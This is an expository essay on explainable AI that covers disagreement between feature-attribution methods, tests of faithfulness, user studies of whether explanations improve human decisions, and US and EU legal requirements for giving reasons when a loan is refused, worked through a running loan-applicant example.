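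Later work found other sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies a model that detects floods in radar images. The scores from a single method can change depending on how the method hides parts of the image. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 data sets to compare models that make the same predictions. Models of the same type, such as two tree models, had similar attributions, but a tree model and a linear model often had very different ones. When they differ, each attribution may still be faithful to its own model.

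### Choosing by intuition

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between explanations of the COMPAS network. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the answers show how people deal with disagreement but not how common it is. Participants who saw a disagreement picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants could give any of these reasons without checking the model's behaviour.

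Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

People who choose explanations by intuition favor plausible ones, meaning those that look convincing, whether or not they are faithful. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification", but models can behave in unlikely ways. If a network's predictions about defendants depended mainly on race, a faithful explanation would look wrong to anyone who expected earlier convictions to matter most, and the more intuitive explanation would hide the fault.

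Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg insisted on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argued that people's ratings can't measure faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model reached its output. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, so a yes-or-no standard would reject almost every method without showing which ones are more faithful. Their proposal leaves open what the degrees should measure.

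### Rival definitions

Sundararajan and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee, look for the right scores by stating axioms that any reasonable attribution should satisfy. The best argument for this is that a proof covers every model, while an experiment covers only the models and data it used, and may go wrong because it feeds the model strange inputs. Sarpong and Commey hold a milder view, that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But people who prefer the same axioms can still disagree. Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, yet Shapley values split the same 12 points 6 to 6 and integrated gradients split them 4 to 8. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

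Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju (2022) treat an explanation as an approximation of the model. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary of their work, popular methods all fit a linear function near the input, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju recommend the method that best approximates the model over the inputs of interest. This lets us measure faithfulness, provided that we agree on the neighbourhood. But even the best linear function may approximate the model poorly. At spread 3, LIME reproduced only 40% of the variation in the loan formula's output.

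Létoffé and colleagues think averages and approximations aren't rigorous enough when the stakes are high. They want the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction, and they pair these with the smallest sets that could alter it if changed. When we capped years in the job at ten, our applicant's debt and missed payments together guaranteed a refusal, and changing either one could reverse it. Each kind of set determines the other, because a set guarantees the prediction only if it includes at least one feature from every set that could alter the prediction. The advantage of a guarantee over a score is that it has no exceptions.

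It also doesn't account for the size of the risk score, since scores of 1.1 and 10 both lead to refusal. The examples in which SHAP scores a deciding feature at zero don't prove that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking for a guarantee.

Madsen and colleagues want scores to predict the effects of stated interventions. This standard is reasonable for anyone who plans to act on an explanation, because a wrong prediction would waste their effort. But someone has to decide which interventions matter, and one score per feature can't predict the effect of changing every combination of interacting features.

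Others start from the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim tested explanations by whether they help people with real work, and Krishnan preferred to discuss the purposes that explanations serve. This saves researchers from perfecting properties that nobody needs. But a false explanation can be useful to someone, such as a lender that wants fewer complaints. It is useless to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, so many tasks require faithfulness anyway.

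### One requirement, left incomplete

The tests of faithfulness disagree as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared several of them on tabular data, and Shanklin and colleagues cite it as evidence that one test can judge an explanation faithful when another judges it unfaithful. They also constructed a small example. A model has four yes-or-no features, all of them "yes", and its output is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They gave three attributions to three tests, two of which look only at the two features with the highest scores:

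| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The attribution in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it scores worst on the other two tests. The last two features can largely replace each other, so removing either one alone has little effect, while removing both lowers the output by 19.

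Shanklin and colleagues propose describing every such test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In the example, infidelity removes one feature at a time, squares the error in the predicted change, and averages the squared errors. Comprehensiveness removes the selected features together, so it makes only one comparison, and a large fall in the model's output gives the explanation a better score.

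They rewrote eight existing tests in this form. Some check whether the scores match the changes in output. Others check whether the output changes when we disturb the important features, or whether it stays about the same when we disturb only the rest. The guarantee that Létoffé and colleagues want seems to fit too. We would compare the original with every input that shares the selected features, and use the worst result instead of the average.

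The eight tests conflict because each one defines a different quantity, so Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that they measure the same quantity with different errors. They also reject the view that the conflict comes from rival ideas of what faithfulness means, like those people have about fairness, because all eight tests share the standard of judging an explanation by the model's outputs.

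Shanklin and colleagues argue that the faithfulness requirement is itself incomplete. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can only judge the accuracy of a definite claim, which a list of scores alone is not. The list (12, 3, 2, 1) could be a prediction of what each removal would do, a ranking, or a way of picking out two important features. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in 2021, and suggested completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues complete it with the setting instead, meaning what the explanation is about, which rules govern it and what purpose it serves. They try this out on the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse. Lipton demanded that anyone who called a model interpretable define the term, and that demand now extends to calling an explanation faithful.

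The argument is convincing for the eight tests, but the choice of tests favors it. The framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains new models, and disputes about a model's internal calculations. We saw two small networks that gave the same output for every input but received different scores from LRP. An engineer might want those scores to differ, while a loan applicant would not. They have rival ideas of faithfulness because they disagree about which facts about the model an explanation should represent. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possibility and limit their conclusion to the kind of test they studied.

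### Can a lender pick a convenient test?

If the right test depends on the setting, a lender might choose a test on which its preferred explanation scores well. Suppose its record of our applicant's missed payments is unreliable, so it would rather name debt as the main reason. It can report the LIME scores at spread 3, which rank debt first, and then measure infidelity with random changes of the same spread. No other list of scores would do better on that test, because LIME's fit minimises the same error that the test measures.

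The framework makes this trick easy to expose because the lender would have to state which inputs it used for comparison, and anyone could see that more than half of them describe impossible applicants. The lender would struggle to justify using those inputs to explain a real refusal.

The protection is weaker when several choices are reasonable. For refused applicants, Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the standard for approval. Our lender accepts risk scores up to 1, and all three of these people score exactly 1:

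| Baseline | Difference from our applicant | Feature that gets all 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | One missed payment instead of two | Missed payments |
| (0.75, 2, 2) | A debt of 7,500 instead of 30,000 | Debt |
| (3, 2, 11) | Eleven years in the job instead of two | Years in job |

Removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same result when they use the same baseline, but even complete agreement between methods wouldn't protect the applicant. The lender could choose the baseline that produced the reason it wanted and defend that baseline as close to the standard for approval. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how to treat features that act together, and they don't try to justify the other two choices in the lending case.

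Requiring one test for every purpose wouldn't solve this, because developers would choose the method built for that test and many readers would get answers that don't address their questions. Who chooses the test, and when, matters more. A regulator or auditor could set the comparisons before the lender computes any scores, just as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the results. The regulator or auditor could also require the lender to disclose whether another reasonable choice would change the main reason. I think the view of Shanklin and colleagues holds up against the objection if there are rules like these, because otherwise asking for a justification mostly favours whoever is best at writing one.

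### What to do when explanations disagree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, but takes no position on whether the explanations are right. The methods may agree only because the model is simple. If the loan formula were linear, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients would agree for any shared baseline. But a lender that switched to a linear formula would not learn which explanation of the old formula was better.

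*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and concludes that we need to check several. It compares a claim that explanations are stable, without naming the method, to a claim of statistical significance without naming the test. But more methods only help if we know how to interpret their differences. We can do this in steps:

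1. **Compare the settings.** Both explanations should concern the same model, output and features. If the methods use baselines, these should match too.
2. **Repeat the calculations.** If a method's scores vary between runs as much as they differ from the other method's scores, we need more samples before we can compare them.
3. **Turn the scores into sentences with units.** "Debt scores 12" and "debt scores 6" look contradictory. "The risk score would fall by 12 if debt alone went to zero" and "debt's average contribution over all orders is 6" are both true.
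4. **If the sentences predict different effects for the same change, run the model.** For half the debt, the gradient predicts that our applicant's risk score would fall by 6, and LIME at spread 3 predicts 19.5. The formula gives 6.
5. **If they answer different questions, use the one the reader asked.** Averaging doesn't help. The average of removal and integrated gradients from the zero baseline is (8, 10, −2), which answers neither question.
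6. **If the reader's question allows several answers, give them all.** An applicant who asks what separated them from approval should hear about all three of the differences in the baseline table.

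## Whether scores help the people who read them

An explanation can answer the right question faithfully and still not help its reader decide. Suppose a loan officer can overrule the formula's refusal of our applicant, and one of the two missed payments on record is a bank's mistake. The Shapley values (6, 6, −2) describe the calculation correctly, but they would be the same if the record were accurate, so the officer can't detect the mistake from them. The officer might also take the 6 for a percentage, or assume that a refusal with reasons attached must be sound. Lipton warned about plausible explanations that misdescribe the model, but the officer can go wrong even with a correct one.

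To find out whether scores help, researchers need tasks with known answers, such as reading X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis. They also need a comparison group that sees the model's predictions without the scores, because predictions often help by themselves. The model also has to be wrong in some cases.

Testing scores only on cases where the model is right can make them look helpful even if they don't improve decisions overall. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 loan cases, and loan officers follow 70 of its right recommendations and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. They decide correctly 80 times. With scores, they trust the model more and follow 75 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones, so they still decide correctly 80 times. But a test that used only the 80 cases where the model was right would show their accuracy rising from 88% to 94%. *Explainable AI decision support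 improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this weakness, because all the advice in the study was correct.

Studies also use "helps" for four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do people like the explanation? | Ratings |
| Understanding | Do they know how the model behaves? | Their guesses at its output for new cases |
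| Appropriate reliance | Do they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | Both rates, counted separately |
| Decision quality | Do they decide better than with the prediction alone? | Share of correct decisions |

### What explanations add to a prediction

Showing people explanations along with a model's predictions improves their decisions very little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases with the help of feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw only the predictions by just 0.09. A difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people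 who saw only predictions, where 50% would mean no benefit.

Even 0.09 may be too high. In the studies with a low risk of bias, Haag found an advantage of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while those with a high risk averaged 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might change these results. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing a person and a model working together with whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants also learned the correct answers as they went, the pair did better by 0.30, although the plausible range for this figure includes zero.

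Feedback could help because it lets people learn when the model tends to be wrong. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any, and none assigned it at random, so those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. Lenders would also find feedback hard to provide, because they learn whether a borrower repays only after months or years and never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

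An older experiment shows that when a person and a model do well together, the explanations may not be the reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right.

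On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that LIME scored highest reached 88%. People with the model's help were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding the explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Bansal and colleagues got the same result on the other two tasks, and explanations written by experts were no better.

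Participants liked some of the explanations anyway. On the law school questions, 63% of those who saw the experts' explanations, with a counter-argument whenever the model was unsure, rated the model's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, so satisfaction ratings alone would have overstated how much the explanations helped.

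### Following a model that is wrong

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out in the overall figures. The loss of accuracy is over-reliance, which means people accepted advice they should have rejected. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

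In medicine, over-reliance on a model can harm patients. In 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with a model's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

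Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the clinicians were about 73% accurate without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

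Some of those heatmaps revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. But a clinician had to realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and that age was a bad reason for the diagnosis. A short sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia for almost everyone over 80" would have required much less inference.

#### When a heatmap did help

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, got better results from people doing their ordinary jobs. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers checked photographs of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a fault, rose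 in both groups:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the model's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without spending longer on each image. The radiologists improved only because they followed more of the correct predictions. They overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones, so the heatmaps might have worsened their performance if the model had been less accurate.

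The difference probably lies in how easily people could check the highlighted spot. The workers could compare it with a photograph of a faultless product. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

Other doctors gained little from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review also describes a test in which 118 non-experts found counterfactual images more understandable, trustworthy and satisfying than LIME or LRP. Their ratings don't show which explanation would lead to better diagnoses.

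### Understanding the model and misreading the chart

A reader who understands a model better may still be worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any differences between the groups' answers had to come from the presentation.

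People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no weights. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction for the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't.

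Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When they added a note that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The participants saw a model's actual weights, not post-hoc scores, but a long list of scores could distract a reader in the same way.

Specialists misread the charts too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists income data with planted problems, a model trained on it, and charts from either SHAP or a model that is readable by design. For one problem, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Another participant commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found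 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in a chart of one prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions. Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the respondents so that the least important features appeared at the top. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

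### Finding faults in data and models

The same study also shows where attributions can be useful. One survey respondent saw the jump in the age chart and asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Investigating that jump would reveal the corrupted records. Attributions have exposed other faults, such as the design flaw in the chemistry network and the irrelevant words that Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier relied on.

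Developers can look through many predictions and need only one to reveal the fault. They can treat a surprising score as a lead and check it by looking at the data, changing the input or retraining the model, though a false lead may waste an afternoon. A clinician with a patient waiting can't make these checks, and a false lead may result in the wrong treatment.

Readers also need to come across a prediction where the problem can show up. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut. An attribution map can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one, so a developer who has never thought about tags may see nothing wrong. When the researchers used images with the tag, the maps usually highlighted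 it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network, even when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only people who had been warned and saw scores for whole concepts, such as "stripes", tended to reject it.

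*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations of networks with and without the shortcut. A developer who suspects nothing is unlikely to have a network without the shortcut to compare against, so the evaluation may show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut without showing that anyone would find it.

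Once a developer does suspect something visible, such as the tag, there is a clear procedure:

1. Choose images that contain the tag and compute scores for the class that it usually accompanies.
2. If the tag scores highly, add it to images of other classes that don't have it.
3. Count how often the network switches to the suspected class.

The last step rules out false alarms because it uses the network's actual predictions. Adebayo and colleagues used this count to confirm which of their networks relied on a shortcut, requiring a switch in more than 85% of cases. They considered a network normal if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

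### How to present the scores

Many of the mistakes that Kaur and colleagues observed began with numbers that the charts didn't explain. The participants also struggled with charts that used different scales, which made a small score in one look as large as a big score in another. We can avoid some of these problems by writing scores out as sentences. For the loan applicant, this could look as follows:

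| Unclear | Clearer |
|---|---|
| Missed payments: +6 | Compared with someone who has no debt, no missed payments and no time in the job, missed payments add 6 points to the risk score. |
| Main factor: debt (8.4) | Debt and missed payments tie. Their order changes when we repeat the calculation. |
| Debt +6, missed payments +6 | Debt and missed payments add 12 points together. Neither would add anything without the other. |
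| Debt makes this applicant likely to default | The formula adds points for debt. This does not show that debt causes people to default. |

The 8.4 in the second row is the kind of estimate we got from ten random orders, when the true scores for debt and missed payments were both 6. A bar chart of that estimate would show debt far ahead of missed payments. Adding a range to each bar helps, but readers may still look only at which bar is longer, so putting tied features on the same line is safer.

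The order in which people see information may also matter. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every price before seeing the model, those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A loan officer could record a provisional decision before opening the scores. The display could also flag unusual applications and show the evidence against the model's answer when its confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues found that showing this evidence made people less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but did not improve their overall accuracy.

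The note about unusual cases has the best support of these suggestions, because a randomised experiment tested it directly. The clearer sentences address observed mistakes but may cause new ones. A lender can check this with little effort before using the display, by asking a few loan officers what the 6 means and then giving them some old applications that the formula got wrong.

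## Giving reasons for a refused loan

Suppose the loan officer lets the formula's refusal stand. The lender now has to write to an applicant whose risk score is 10 when the limit is 1, and must decide which reasons the letter should give.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Congress added this duty in 1976 to discourage discrimination, show people where they fell short and let them correct mistakes.

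The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which adds detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason.
- The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.
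- The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can just say "length of residence".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must cover both the score and the person's judgment. A feature attribution can supply only the first part.

The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

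Both ways suit a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The loan formula multiplies debt and missed payments, so neither has its own points. The lender needs a rule for splitting the product between them before it can rank its reasons.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for notices.

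Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, though in July 2026 the web page of the 2022 circular still didn't mention the withdrawal.

The lender's duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues (2026) also treat the official interpretation as unaffected. But the CFPB is now less likely to enforce the duty. In its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it announced that it was cutting enforcement to what the law strictly requires. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and planned to review each document.

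The notice does not criticise either circular on refusals. The National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and finds that the notice questions the content of none, although a footnote in the notice does criticise a 2023 opinion about fees.

In a separate change that took effect on 21 July 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lending policy could count as discrimination because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended them. The new rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race. Notices are mainly supposed to discourage the kind of discrimination that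 this ban covers.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to get reasons from a complex model. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe these steps:

1. Express the model's output as log-odds of default, a raw score.
2. Choose a reference, meaning a profile that the model would accept.
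3. Combine strongly correlated features into groups, such as several measures of late payment.
4. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the groups, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline. This is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
5. Give the groups with the largest contributions as the reasons.

The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure, which doesn't show that it uses it.

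Our applicant's contributions are the Shapley values we already have. With the typical approved applicant as the reference, they are (5, 6, 0), so missed payments are the main reason. With the zero baseline, debt and missed payments tie at 6 points each, so the procedure doesn't determine which to list first.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card data with ten features. One refused customer had a predicted default risk of 86%. When they scored the features separately, three of the four largest contributions came from measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have given nearly the same reason three times. After they grouped the features, late payments accounted for 76% of the difference from the reference and the age of the credit history for 30%. A small negative contribution from balances brought the total back to 100%.

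Another customer had a predicted risk of 29%, just above the limit of 25%. Credit age explained 59% of the difference between this customer and the reference, and recent credit inquiries explained 36%. But the reference had a risk of only 1.6%. In log-odds, the customer was 3.24 above the reference and only 0.22 above the limit, so about 93% of the difference lay between the reference and the limit. The explanation therefore mostly covered why the customer was riskier than an excellent borrower, although approval required only an acceptable risk.

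### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examined what this procedure assumes about a good notice. For notices of the same length, choosing the largest contributions is equivalent to ranking every possible notice by

(1/k) · Σ φ_g,

where k is the number of reasons, φ_g is the B-Shap contribution of factor g, and the sum runs over the factors named. With the typical approved applicant as the reference, a two-reason notice scores 5.5 if it names debt and missed payments, 3 if it names missed payments and years in the job, and 2.5 if it names debt and years in the job.

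They also prove that a test of faithfulness produces the same ranking. The test replaces different sets of factors with the reference's values and calculates the correlation between the fall in the risk score and the share of the notice's reasons in each set. For one-reason notices in the loan example, the correlation is 0.62 for missed payments, 0.43 for debt and −0.52 for years in the job. The procedure therefore reflects the model's behaviour in this specific sense, but whether that suits a refusal notice depends on the reference and on how the procedure treats factors that act together.

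#### The reference

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, one of the two official methods uses people who only just passed, and applicants want to know where they fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but didn't use one in their example.

The argument is good, but the law doesn't require that choice, since the other official method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Closeness to the limit alone doesn't settle the choice of reference either. The zero baseline has a risk score of 0, which is closer to the limit of 1 than the typical approved applicant's score of −1. But few real applicants have no debt, no missed payments and no time in their job.

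The lender could average over real customers who only just passed, instead of relying on one profile. Suppose it finds ten, all with a risk score of 1. Six differ from our applicant only in missed payments (one instead of two), three only in debt (7,500), and one only in years in the job (eleven). Each comparison attributes the whole 9-point difference in score to one feature. The averages are 5.4 points for missed payments, 2.7 for debt and 0.9 for years in the job.

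The result still depends on which customers the lender includes. If it keeps only the four who also missed two payments, because they most resemble the applicant, missed payments score 0 and debt scores 6.75. The notice then no longer lists missed payments, which had been the main reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. Sudjianto had helped design the Wells Fargo procedure. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a long-overdue payment, and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency was the main reason for the refusal. Those with payment histories more like the applicant's used 27% of their revolving credit on average. When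 the applicant was compared only with them, under the same model, revolving credit use became the main reason.

The broad sample is safer for a notice. Matching people on their payment history removes that history from the explanation, even if it is why the lender refused the loan, and under the official interpretation a notice must not leave out a principal reason.

#### Factors that act together

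The legal setting is less helpful for handling interactions between factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

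Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case. But when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would name neither. Dividing the joint effect among the factors suits a notice that reports shares of responsibility, while changing one factor at a time suits a notice that helps people find errors. The law requires "principal reasons" but doesn't specify which meaning applies.

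Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit used as one group, because the percentage is calculated from the other two. But a large score for the group doesn't show whether the notice should give "high balance", "low limit" or "high use of credit" as the reason.

The lender also can't settle these questions by measuring how informative each factor is about default. Suppose people with a certain record default 10% of the time, and learning about their credit cards raises the estimate to 20%. The log-odds of default then rise by 0.81, a change Sudjianto and Burakov call conditional weight of evidence. It is useful to a credit analyst, but they stress that it isn't a reason for refusal. The notice has to explain the score the lender used, and this measure only describes what can be learned about borrowers from a factor.

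### Contesting the decision

A US notice can follow the rules by giving only "missed payments" as the reason for refusal. This fails Lipton's test of giving people a claim they can check and dispute, because the applicant doesn't know how many missed payments the lender counted. "Our records show two missed payments, in March and June" takes one more line and lets the applicant look for a mistake. If the missed June payment was the bank's error, the corrected risk score is 1, and the lender should have approved the loan.

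Adding the attribution would not help much. The scores (5, 6, 0) can't reveal a wrong record, and they leave out parts of the formula that the applicant might think unfair. With this applicant's debt, the first missed payment adds 3 points and the second adds 9, but the 6 in the attribution doesn't show that.

European law puts more weight on what the person can understand. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data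 would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The statement "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved your loan" shows our applicant how different data would have changed the result, which the attribution (5, 6, 0) does not. The judgment doesn't prescribe a method, so a lender could still use an attribution to decide which changes to mention.

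### Using a model people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong for theirs. She also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, especially on tables of meaningful features such as credit records.

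Additive models fit the notice requirement well. They calculate a separate number for each feature, which can follow a curve instead of a straight line, and add the numbers up. Nair and colleagues show that a feature's contribution is its number for the applicant minus its number for the reference. There are no joint effects to divide, and the official methods apply directly. Some newer additive models also include interactions between pairs of features, but only the effects of these pairs need to be divided, and a lender can display each one as a curve or table for people to inspect.

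The main reply is that scoring each fact separately can miss how the facts affect each other. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a traditional scorecard assigns the same points for using 85% of one's credit whether the person has a spotless fifteen-year history or a two-year history with recent late payments. A model that combines these facts might judge both people better.

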